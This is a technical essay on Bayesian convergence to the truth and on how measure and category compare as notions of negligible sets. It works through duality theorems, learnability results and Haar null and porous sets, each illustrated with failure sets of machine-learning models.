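Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 by questioning countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities, on which Lévy's theorem depends. Without this rule, a learner can be certain that a change will happen at some finite time and still give probability zero to its happening at any particular time.

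As Cisewski and colleagues describe it, Elga's example uses a coin whose bias changes at a time the learner always expects to lie ahead. The chance of heads goes either from 10% to 90% or from 90% to 10%, and the learner considers the two cases equally likely. Suppose the long-run frequency of heads is 10%. The record eventually shows about 10% heads, but the learner still expects the change to come, so it becomes nearly certain that the long-run frequency is 90%. Elga concludes that this learner gives positive probability to its own failure and is therefore modest.

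Cisewski and colleagues dispute this. The learner goes wrong only after the change, and it assigns probability zero to ever seeing a record that long. At every stage, it assigns probability one to the claim that its probabilities will converge to the truth.

They agree that other priors without countable additivity do fail to converge. If the chance of heads before the change is 50% in both cases, no record gives any evidence about what comes later, so the learner's probability for each case stays at ½ forever. But they consider such a learner unreasonable, because it knows in advance that no evidence will help it. Giving up countable additivity can thus remove the certainty of success, but the resulting learners cannot learn from evidence.

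### Questions on which convergence is typical

In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando keeps the standard Bayesian framework and asks which questions lead to the conflict. Her positive results assume a prior with full support, so the learner does not rule out any finite record in advance. The table applies her classification and Belot's example to a stream of correct and incorrect answers.

| Question | Streams on which the learner converges to the truth |
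|---|---|
| Does the model fail in its first 1,000 answers? | all, for every prior with full support |
| Does the model ever fail? | a comeagre set, for every prior with full support |
| Does the model fail only finitely often? | a comeagre set for the fair-coin prior, a meagre set for an open-minded one |
| Does the failure rate settle at ½? | a meagre set for the fair-coin prior |

A finite record is enough to answer the first question. More generally, a quantity is continuous if a long enough prefix of the stream determines it to any desired accuracy. The learner estimates a quantity by averaging its value over the streams that share the observed prefix. If the quantity is continuous, its values on these streams are all close to the true value once the prefix is long enough, so the estimate converges to the true value on every stream.

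The second question belongs to the next level, Baire class 1, which includes all questions whose answer a finite record can either confirm or refute. By a theorem of Baire, a quantity in this class is continuous at a comeagre set of streams, and the averaging argument works at each of them. The answer to "Does the model ever fail?" is continuous everywhere except at the stream with no failures, where a fair-coin learner remains certain that the model will eventually fail.

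The guarantee no longer holds from Baire class 2 upwards. For any computable prior with full support, Zaffora Blando finds a quantity at each of these levels that the learner gets right only on a meagre set. Her example at level 2 is whether the stream is Martin-Löf random with respect to the learner's prior, which roughly means that it passes every computable statistical test that almost all streams pass. The learner always assigns probability one to the stream being random. Under its own prior, it is right with probability one, but it is wrong on a comeagre set.

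Convergence is again typical if a computer can approximate the quantity to any accuracy on a suitable probability-one set of streams. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) uses notions of randomness to characterise exactly where Lévy's theorem holds for several classes of computable quantities, and gives information about how fast the estimates converge.

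These results limit the scope of Belot's objection but do not show whether it is sound. Zaffora Blando calls the relevance of topological typicality to rational belief divisive. She quotes Simon Huttegger's view that topology is about closeness and probability is about rational belief, so there is no reason to expect general principles linking them. She also points out that no prior can be open-minded about every event, which weakens Belot's reason for preferring the priors that fail most widely.

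Apart from Elga's example, the mathematics is not in dispute. The open questions are whether a comeagre failure set is a reason for doubt when the learner's own prior gives it probability zero, and whether rationality should permit or require open-mindedness in Belot's sense.

### No free lunches without a measure

No-free-lunch theorems describe limits on what any general-purpose learning method can achieve. According to one well-known kind, all methods perform equally well on average over the possible tasks. This average requires a probability distribution over tasks, and the result holds only for some distributions. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, avoids choosing a distribution by using category, though this still requires a topology.

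His simplest learner guesses the next bit of a stream from the bits so far. It can be any function from finite records to guesses, so the results cover every deterministic method, including neural networks. He considers two standards of success:

- If the learner must eventually stop making mistakes, it succeeds on only countably many streams. The record up to its last mistake determines the rest of the stream, and there are only countably many finite records.
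- If only the share of mistakes must tend to zero, it succeeds on uncountably many streams, but they are still meagre. After any record of length L, we can add L bits that each contradict the learner's guess, so that at least half of all its guesses have been wrong. On a comeagre set of streams, this happens infinitely often.

There is also no best learner. Given any learner and any countable list of streams, Belot constructs another learner that succeeds wherever the original does and also on every listed stream. At the n-th guess, the new learner considers only the first log₂ n streams on the list and follows the first one that matches the record. If none matches, it copies the original learner. Each listed stream can cause only one new mistake, because after that it no longer matches the record, so the first 2ⁿ guesses include at most n new mistakes. The new learner's failure set is still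 comeagre.

The result in this case is similar for measure. If a fair coin generates the stream, every learner is wrong half the time with probability one. Much of the difficulty therefore arises because most streams, in the sense of either measure or category, contain no pattern to learn.

In Belot's more demanding comparison, the learner forecasts probabilities, so this excuse no longer applies. A source, meaning any probability distribution over streams, generates the data, and the learner tries to match the source's probabilities. If the source is a fair coin, a learner that always forecasts 50% succeeds perfectly.

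Laplace's rule is another example. After k ones in n bits, it forecasts a one with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). For a coin of any bias strictly between 0 and 1, its forecasts for the next toss converge to the true chance, but its forecasts for some other events do not. The event that the long-run frequency of ones equals the coin's bias has probability one for the coin, but Laplace's rule always gives it probability zero.

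Belot uses three standards for a learner's success. The strictest requires the learner's probabilities for all events to converge uniformly to the source's. The second requires convergence only for the next bit, and the weakest also allows exceptions that become arbitrarily rare. By each standard, the sources on which a given learner succeeds form a meagre set in the space of all sources.

The strictest standard is the kind of agreement that Cisewski and colleagues want evidence to produce. A learner meets it exactly when the source is absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's prior. So for any one learner, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies only to a meagre set of sources. We cannot infer from this how often real sources satisfy the condition.

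### Learnable classes by effective measure and category

These theorems include many streams that no computer could generate. If we allow only computable streams, ordinary measure and category become useless for comparing successes with failures. Only countably many streams are computable, so every set of them is meagre, and it is also null for any distribution that gives each single stream probability zero.

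Kurt Mehlhorn introduced an effective version of category in 1973. A set of computable streams is effectively meagre if the responder in the Banach–Mazur game has a computable strategy for keeping the stream out of the set. The set of all computable streams is not effectively meagre, so the notion is not trivial. A set has effective measure zero if some computable strategy for betting on each bit at fair odds wins unlimited money on every stream in the set.

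*Measure, category and learning theory* (Fortnow and colleagues, 1995) and its journal version, *On the relative sizes of learnable sets* (Kurtz, Smith and colleagues, 1998), use both measure and category to compare classes of learnable streams. For a computable learner that always produces a guess, the computable streams on which it eventually stops making mistakes form an effectively meagre set, because the responder can contradict the learner's next guess on every turn.

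Those streams also have effective measure zero. A gambler can bet half their money on each of the learner's guesses. Once the mistakes stop, each correct guess increases the gambler's money by half, so it grows without limit.

A learner that outputs a program for the stream can succeed on a larger class of streams than one that guesses bits. With all computer programs numbered, a stream is self-describing if it begins with k ones and a zero and program number k generates the whole stream. The learner reads off k and outputs program k, which is correct for every self-describing stream.

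Fortnow and colleagues observed that this class is not effectively meagre. Belot explains their argument as follows. Suppose the responder has a computable strategy. The opener starts with k ones and a zero, then always writes 0. The resulting stream depends computably on k. The recursion theorem lets a program use its own number, so for some k, the program numbered k generates the stream that results from k. That stream is self-describing, so the responder loses.

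A similar argument works against any computable betting strategy. After the first k ones and the zero, we choose each further bit so that the strategy gains nothing, and the recursion theorem again gives a suitable k. The class therefore does not have effective measure zero either.

No computable learner that must always guess the next bit can master all self-describing streams, even if it may make mistakes at a rate that tends to zero. To use the description, it would have to run program k, the program the stream describes, which may never produce the next bit if the stream is not self-describing. A learner that may stay silent when the program produces no next bit can master all self-describing streams.

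Fortnow and colleagues found that learnable classes quickly become large as the standard of learning is relaxed, but that the streams outside any learnable class also form a large set.

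## Which theorems hold for both measure and category

The results about learnable streams came in pairs, one for measure and one for category, with similar proofs. Many classical theorems also come in such pairs. Under an extra assumption about infinite sets, there is a map of the real line that turns every null set into a meagre set and every meagre set into a null set. Other theorems, including most that give numbers, have no counterpart.

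### A map that exchanges null and meagre sets

The extra assumption is the continuum hypothesis: the members of any uncountable set of real numbers pair off, one to one, with all the real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Wacław Sierpiński used it in 1934 to relate null sets to meagre sets, and Paul Erdős strengthened his result in 1943. Jung and Lai (2024), in *Topological Erdős Similarity Conjecture and Strong Measure Zero Sets*, state the theorem in this form:

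**Under the continuum hypothesis, there is a one-to-one map f of the line onto itself such that f(f(x)) = x for every x, and a set X is null if and only if f(X) is meagre.**

Because f is its own inverse, X is meagre if and only if f(X) is null. The construction starts by splitting the line into a meagre set A and a null set B.

1. Every meagre set lies inside a meagre set that is a countable union of closed sets (complements of open sets), as cp4space's *Meagre sets and null sets* notes. There are only as many such unions as there are real numbers, so the continuum hypothesis lets us order them so that each has only countably many before it.
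2. Start with A and add these unions one at a time. At every stage we have added only countably many, so the total is still meagre. Each stage adds a layer of new points, and we can include extra points to make every layer uncountable. Every single point is a meagre set, so the layers eventually use up all of B.
3. In the same way, start with B and add null sets, in layers that use up all of A.
4. Match the points of each layer of B, one to one, with those of the corresponding layer of A, and let f swap matched points.

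Any meagre set is contained in the union of A and countably many layers of B. The map f sends A to B and layers of B to layers of A, so it sends the meagre set into the union of B and countably many layers of A, which is null. The same argument works in the other direction.

If a statement uses only null sets, meagre sets and notions from pure set theory, such as membership, unions, complements and the number of elements, the map lets us swap "null" and "meagre" without changing whether the statement is true. The map does not cover statements about distance, addition, continuity or probabilities such as 10⁻⁶, so we cannot use it to determine whether a failure is stable or how far most inputs are from one.

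Oxtoby proves that no such map can also turn every interval into a measurable set, meaning one with a well-defined length. Suppose f were a map that did. As an interval around the rational qᵢ shrinks, the part of its image inside the unit interval shrinks to at most one point, so we can choose an interval around qᵢ whose image fills less than 1/2^(i+1) of the unit interval. The chosen intervals form a dense open set, and its image fills less than half of the unit interval. The points outside this set are nowhere dense, so their image is null. The two images together cover the unit interval, so its length would be less than 1/2, which is a contradiction.

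So f maps some interval of failures to a set with no well-defined probability, and nobody could use it to convert one failure set into another. Its main use is to suggest theorems. The chapter *The Sierpinski-Erdös Duality Theorem* (Oxtoby, 1980) describes looking for a category version of a measure theorem, or the reverse, as often a useful guide. The suggested theorem usually needs its own proof.

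### Five pairs

The pairs of theorems below need conditions that exclude very irregular sets. A set is measurable if it differs from a countable intersection of open sets only by a null set. It has the property of Baire if it differs from an open set only by a meagre set. Any failure set built from balls by countable unions, countable intersections and complements satisfies both conditions.

| Measure | Category | Conditions |
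|---|---|---|
| Fubini: E is null exactly when almost all its slices are null | Kuratowski–Ulam: E is meagre exactly when all its slices are meagre, apart from a meagre set of slices | E is measurable, or has the property of Baire; the spaces are, for example, Euclidean |
| Kolmogorov: a tail set has probability 0 or 1 | Topological zero–one law: a tail set is meagre or comeagre | The set is measurable and the entries independent, or the set has the property of Baire |
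| Steinhaus: if E is not null, it overlaps every sufficiently small shift of itself | Piccard: the same if E is not meagre | E is measurable, or has the property of Baire |
| Poincaré: almost every point of E returns to E infinitely often | The same for all points of E outside a meagre set | The motion preserves a finite volume; for category, it is also continuous in both directions and E is open |
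| Sierpiński set: uncountable, but shares only countably many points with any null set | Luzin set: the same for meagre sets | The continuum hypothesis guarantees that both exist |

*Category–Measure Duality* (Bingham and Ostaszewski, 2025) gives recurrence and the zero–one law as examples of duality that do not need the continuum hypothesis. The theorems about slices and shifts do not need it either.

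### Splitting failures by context

Suppose an input is a pair (x, y), where x is a context, such as the temperature of a camera, and y is the query. The slice of the failure set E at x consists of the queries that fail in context x. By Fubini's theorem for measure and the Kuratowski–Ulam theorem for category, E is negligible if its slices are negligible in all but a negligible set of contexts, so an engineer can examine one context at a time. As with countable unions, "negligible" must have the same meaning throughout.

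Both theorems depend on their conditions on E. Under the continuum hypothesis, we can order the real numbers so that each has only countably many before it. Suppose that a model fails on (x, y) exactly when y comes before x in this order. In every context x, only countably many queries y fail. But each query fails in all but countably many contexts, so slicing the failure set by query instead of by context suggests that the model nearly always fails. This set is not measurable and does not have the property of Baire, so neither theorem applies.

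Oxtoby considers the two theorems strikingly similar but their proofs very different, and he could not find a general theorem that includes both. Unlike Kuratowski and Ulam's theorem, Fubini's theorem also gives the overall error rate as the average of the error rates in the separate contexts. If 1% of contexts have an error rate of 10% and the rest have none, the overall rate is 0.1%.

### Requirements on the long run

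A set of streams is a tail set if changing finitely many entries of a stream never moves it into or out of the set. "The model fails infinitely often" and "the failure rate converges" both define tail sets, but "the model fails at least once" does not.

If a fair coin generates the stream, a tail set T has the same probability after every prefix of a given length. It is therefore independent of every event that depends on only finitely many entries. Such events approximate any measurable set, including T, as closely as we like, so T is independent of itself. Its probability p then satisfies p = p², so p is 0 or 1.

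The proof for category also works by replacing one prefix with another. If T has the property of Baire and is not comeagre, then some prefix has only a meagre set of continuations in T. Replacing that prefix with another of the same length changes only finitely many entries, so the same holds for every prefix of that length. There are finitely many such prefixes, so T is meagre.

A random source of this kind thus meets a long-run requirement with probability one or zero. In the Banach–Mazur game, the responder can always decide whether the requirement holds, by forcing T if it is comeagre and preventing it if it is meagre. The two outcomes can still differ. For example, a random source's failure rate almost surely settles, but the responder can keep it from settling. Oxtoby observes that the analogy between measure and category extends to the zero–one law and recurrence, but not to the law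 of large numbers or the ergodic theorem, which concerns how often a system returns. He knew of no general criterion for when a theorem about measure has a valid category version.

*On zero-one laws* cites a category version of the Hewitt–Savage law, published in 1974. The law covers sets of streams where reordering finitely many entries of a stream never moves it into or out of the set. One example is the set of streams in which the number of failures equals the number of correct answers infinitely often. This is not a tail set, because changing one answer shifts the difference between the two counts at every later point.

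### Failures that return

The theorems of Steinhaus and Piccard limit what a small fixed correction can achieve. Suppose engineers try to repair a model by adding the same change v to every input, such as a slight increase in brightness. If the failure set E is not negligible and v is small enough, some failing input x still fails when changed to x + v. This holds even when E has no stable failures.

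If a measurable set E on the line is not null, the Lebesgue density theorem gives an interval in which E fills at least three quarters of the length. With the interval scaled to length 1, the part of E inside it and a copy of that part shifted by v would, if disjoint, fill at least 1.5 units of an interval of length 1 + |v|, which is impossible when |v| is below ½. For category, a set E that has the property of Baire and is not meagre contains all of some ball except a meagre set. If the shift is small, the ball overlaps its shifted copy. E and its shifted copy each miss only a meagre part of this overlap, and two meagre sets cannot cover it, so E and its copy intersect.

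Poincaré's theorem concerns systems that return to failure on their own. Suppose that a simulated machine without friction moves by a fixed rule that preserves volume, within a space of total volume 1. Let E be an open set of failing states, and let W be the states in E from which the machine never returns to E. For each n = 0, 1, 2, …, the states that reach W after n steps form a set with the same volume as W. These sets do not overlap and the total volume is 1, so W has volume zero. If the rule and its inverse are continuous, W and each of these sets are also nowhere dense. Any state in E that returns only finitely often eventually reaches W, so all such states lie in the countable union of these sets and are negligible in both senses.

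A visit to the failure region E is therefore almost never the last. Measure, unlike category, also gives a bound on the time to the first return. Averaged over E, that time is at most 1/μ(E) steps, which is a billion steps for a region of volume 10⁻⁹.

Luzin and Sierpiński sets are less useful as failure sets. A Luzin set is null, because only countably many of its points lie in the meagre set A and the rest lie in the null set B. It is not meagre, because it is uncountable and shares only countably many points with any meagre set. Sierpiński sets are meagre but not null, by the same argument with "null" and "meagre" exchanged. Neither kind of set can be built from intervals by countable operations, so the failure set of an ordinary program cannot be a Luzin or Sierpiński set.

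### Perturbations and addition

Shifting a null set gives a null set, and shifting a meagre set gives a meagre set. But the two families behave differently when a statement combines several shifts. Bartoszyński, in *A Note on Duality Between Measure and Category*, uses this difference to show that no map exchanging null and meagre sets can preserve addition, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). He works with infinite sequences of bits, added position by position without carrying. His proof uses the following statement, which is true for meagre sets and false for null sets:

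**For every negligible set F there is a negligible set F′ such that any two shifted copies of F fit inside one shifted copy of F′.**

If F is a failure set, the inputs that fail after a perturbation v form a shifted copy of F. The statement therefore means that a single negligible set can be shifted to cover the failures caused by any two perturbations.

For category, we must find for each meagre set F a meagre set F′ such that any two shifted copies of F lie in a single shifted copy of F′. We can cut the positions of a sequence into consecutive blocks and choose a pattern p so that every sequence in F matches p on only finitely many whole blocks. We then merge the blocks in pairs and let F′ be the set of all sequences that match p on only finitely many merged blocks. To cover the copies of F shifted by v and w, we shift F′ by the sequence that equals v on the first block of each pair and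 w on the second. A sequence outside this copy of F′ matches the shifted pattern on infinitely many merged blocks. It therefore matches p shifted by v on infinitely many of the original blocks, and likewise p shifted by w, so it lies outside both copies of F.

The argument fails for null sets because two shifted copies of a small set can overlap too little. The statement is equivalent to saying that any two shifted copies of F′ overlap in a set that contains a shifted copy of F. If F′ takes up a share δ of the patterns in some block, two randomly shifted copies overlap in a share of only δ² on average. Bartoszyński constructs a null set F that is too large for these overlaps, no matter which null set F′ we choose.

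His proof also rules out a weaker kind of map, one that sends every shift of a set to some shift of the set's image. Marcin Kysiak extended the main result to the real line. *Duality Between Measure and Category in Uncountable Locally Compact Abelian Polish Groups* (Balka, 2012) extended it to a large class of spaces with addition, including pixel space of any finite dimension.

Jung and Lai describe a related case where duality suggests something false. A set has strong measure zero, a notion Borel introduced, if for any positive lengths ε₁, ε₂, … we can cover it with intervals I₁, I₂, … where each Iₙ is shorter than εₙ. Let X be the set of perturbations that an attacker can use. By a theorem of Galvin, Mycielski and Solovay, X has strong measure zero exactly when, for every meagre failure set, some input remains correct under all perturbations in X. X is called strongly meagre if the same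 holds for every null failure set.

A countable union of sets of strong measure zero has strong measure zero, but the dual rule for strongly meagre sets fails under the continuum hypothesis. Bartoszyński and Saharon Shelah proved that, under this hypothesis, even the union of two strongly meagre sets need not be strongly meagre. Two attackers may therefore each leave some input safe, whatever the null failure set, yet leave none safe for some null failure set when they pool their perturbations. The map f exists under the same hypothesis, but it cannot translate the rule for unions because the definitions involve addition, which f does not preserve.

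Every countable set of perturbations has both properties. The Cantor set is null and nowhere dense but has neither. Erdős, Kunen and Mauldin proved that, for the Cantor set and any similar set, there is a null failure set that the perturbations can reach from every input on the line.

### Convergence during training

Egorov's theorem states that if a sequence of measurable functions on the unit interval converges at every point, then for any ε > 0 it converges uniformly outside some set of measure less than ε. "Uniformly" means that for any given tolerance, all functions from some index onward are within that tolerance of the limit at every remaining point.

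Suppose engineers save a version of a model after each round of training, and for every input the saved versions are correct from some round onwards. Let Eₙ be the set of inputs on which at least one version from round n onwards fails. These sets shrink as n grows and have no point in common, so μ(Eₙ) tends to zero. Therefore, for any ε > 0, there is a round after which the inputs on which at least one later version fails have total probability below ε.

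A category analogue would let us remove a meagre set and find one round from which every other input is correct. This is false if, for example, version n fails exactly on the interval between 0 and 1/n. Every input is eventually correct, but each Eₙ contains an interval, so it is not meagre. If the sets Eₙ have the property of Baire, the Baire category theorem gives only a local result, that every ball contains a smaller ball in which, from some round onwards, all inputs outside a meagre set are correct.

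Oxtoby gives a counterexample that also applies to repairing failures one kind at a time. Suppose there is one kind of failure for each rational qᵢ, and j rounds of repair confine it to the inputs within 1/j of qᵢ. We must choose a finite number of rounds for each kind. If we choose 2^(i+21) rounds for kind i, the remaining failures form the set G₂₀, whose probability is below one in a million. Larger numbers make this probability as small as we like. But the remaining failures are never small in the sense of category, because they form a dense open set whatever numbers we choose, and such a set is comeagre. If we take countably many such repair plans, the failures that survive all of them are still comeagre.

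### Without the continuum hypothesis

If the continuum hypothesis is false, the smallest size of a non-null set can differ from the smallest size of a non-meagre set. Let ℵ₁ be the smallest uncountable size. The standard axioms allow every set of ℵ₁ real numbers to be null while some such set is not meagre, and they also allow the reverse. Either situation rules out a map that exchanges the null and meagre sets, so, as Bartoszyński notes, the standard axioms cannot prove that such a map exists.

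This hardly affects engineering, because lists of failures or kinds of failure are countable, and a countable union of negligible sets is negligible whether or not the continuum hypothesis is true.

### Why category has no error rate

The missing numbers cannot come from a probability distribution that gives probability zero to every meagre set, because no such distribution exists on the line. Each distribution on the line gives probability zero to some comeagre set, and so probability one to its complement, which is meagre.

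Three kinds of result about failures therefore have no direct counterpart in category:

- **Error rates.** A small ball of failures and a large one are both simply "not meagre".
- **Sample sizes.** A long run of random tests without a failure limits the error rate, at a stated confidence level. A finite list of test inputs is itself meagre, so a perfect score on it is compatible with a comeagre failure set, and category provides no confidence level.
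- **Isoperimetry.** In a space with many dimensions, a failure set of modest probability can lie close to most inputs. In category, knowing only that a failure set is not meagre gives no such result. It may be one small ball, and its r-neighbourhood is then just a slightly larger ball.

Another approach changes the topology instead of the measure. In the density topology on the line, a measurable set is open if, for each of its points, the fraction of an interval centred there that the set fills tends to 1 as the interval shrinks. Oxtoby shows that in this topology the null sets, the nowhere dense sets and the meagre sets are the same, so the line can no longer be split into a null set and a meagre set.

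This topology also gives a useful notion of stability, in which a failure is stable when nearly all sufficiently small random changes to the input leave it failing. Almost every point of the fat Cantor set S is stable in this sense, although none is stable in the ordinary sense. A drawback is that every countable set becomes closed, so a sequence of inputs converges only if it eventually stops changing. In this topology, category agrees with measure about which sets are negligible and adds no information about approximation or adaptive opponents.

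### Haar null sets for infinite-dimensional inputs

Some inputs are functions, such as a temperature curve over a day. The space of such functions has no useful volume that stays the same under all shifts. Some measures stay the same under some shifts, but Pantsulaia (2002) proves in *Duality of Measure and Category in Infinite-Dimensional Separable Hilbert Space ℓ2* that a version of Oxtoby's duality principle fails for one of them.

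The definition of Haar null sets, the shy sets introduced earlier, does not require choosing a volume. A failure set is Haar null if there is one random perturbation that, added to any input, leads to a failure with probability zero. *Cardinal Invariants of Haar Null and Haar Meager Sets* (Elekes and Poór, 2019) credits this definition to J. P. R. Christensen and describes a category version due to Udayan Darji. In a space of functions, a failure set built from balls by countable operations is Haar meagre if there is a continuous family of perturbations, indexed by a compact space, such that for every input the perturbations leading to a failure form a meagre part of the family.

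Suppose that a model fails only on daily temperature curves that start and end at exactly the same temperature. If we add a straight line that rises from 0 to t over the day, with t between 0 and 1, at most one value of t makes the start and end temperatures equal. The same family of lines therefore shows that the failure set is both Haar null and Haar meagre. If an engineer chooses t uniformly at random, the perturbed curve almost surely avoids the failure, whatever the original curve. This conclusion requires no distribution over temperature curves.

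Countable unions of Haar null sets are Haar null, and countable unions of Haar meagre sets are Haar meagre. In finite dimensions, "Haar null" and "Haar meagre" mean the same as "null" and "meagre". Elekes and Z. Vidnyánszky showed that in some infinite-dimensional spaces, the rule for Haar null sets cannot be extended much beyond countable unions. In the space of infinite integer sequences, for example, some collection of ℵ₁ Haar null sets has a union that is not Haar null, whether or not the continuum hypothesis holds.

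Haar null sets give "almost every input" a meaning close to probability, but they do not remove the conflict with category. The curves whose temperature at the start of the day lies in B form a Haar null set, and those whose temperature then lies in A form a Haar meagre set, by a lemma of Elekes and Poór. Together, these two sets contain every curve.

Ordinary category can be further from the intended meaning. Consider infinite sequences of sensor readings that tend to zero, with distance given by the largest difference between corresponding readings. Suppose a model fails whenever no reading is negative. This failure set is nowhere dense, because readings far along the sequence are so close to zero that a tiny change makes one of them negative. But it contains a shifted copy of every compact set, since adding a suitable sequence of positive numbers to every member of the compact set leaves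 no negative readings. Elekes and Poór note that no set with this property is Haar null or Haar meagre. For any random perturbation drawn from a compact set, there is a starting input such that the model fails with probability one when the perturbation is added.

### Porous sets

In finite dimensions, σ-porous sets are negligible in both senses. A set E is porous if for each point x in E there is a constant c > 0 such that, for arbitrarily small r, the ball of radius r around x contains a ball of radius cr that is disjoint from E. A σ-porous set is a countable union of porous sets.

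A porous set E is nowhere dense, since every ball that meets E contains a smaller ball free of it. It is also null. Around each point x of E, there are arbitrarily small balls that contain a ball free of E whose radius is at least a fixed fraction c of theirs. In n dimensions, the free ball takes up at least cⁿ of the larger ball's volume, so E cannot have density 1 at x. By the Lebesgue density theorem, a set that is not null has density 1 at almost every one of its points.

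The ordinary Cantor set is porous, because at every scale each of its points lies near a gap of comparable size. The rationals are σ-porous, although they are dense. The fat Cantor set S is not σ-porous, because it has positive measure. The Liouville numbers are not σ-porous either, because they are comeagre. A flat boundary between two classes is porous with c = ½, since a ball centred on the boundary contains a ball of half its radius on either side. More generally, tame failure sets with zero volume are σ-porous, because they consist of finitely many smooth pieces of lower dimension.

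If engineers prove that each failure kind on a countable list is σ-porous, the whole list is negligible in both measure and category. Porosity also gives a quantitative bound, which category does not. At arbitrarily small search distances from a failing input, there is a ball of correct inputs whose radius is at least a fixed proportion c of the search distance. However, random changes may rarely find that ball. With c = ½ and 784 pixels, a ball of the minimum radius takes up only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the space searched, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

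A failure set that is not σ-porous can still be negligible, since some closed null sets on the line are not σ-porous. In infinite dimensions, a porous set may not be negligible in the probabilistic sense. For example, the set of sequences with no negative reading is porous with c = ¼ but not Haar null.
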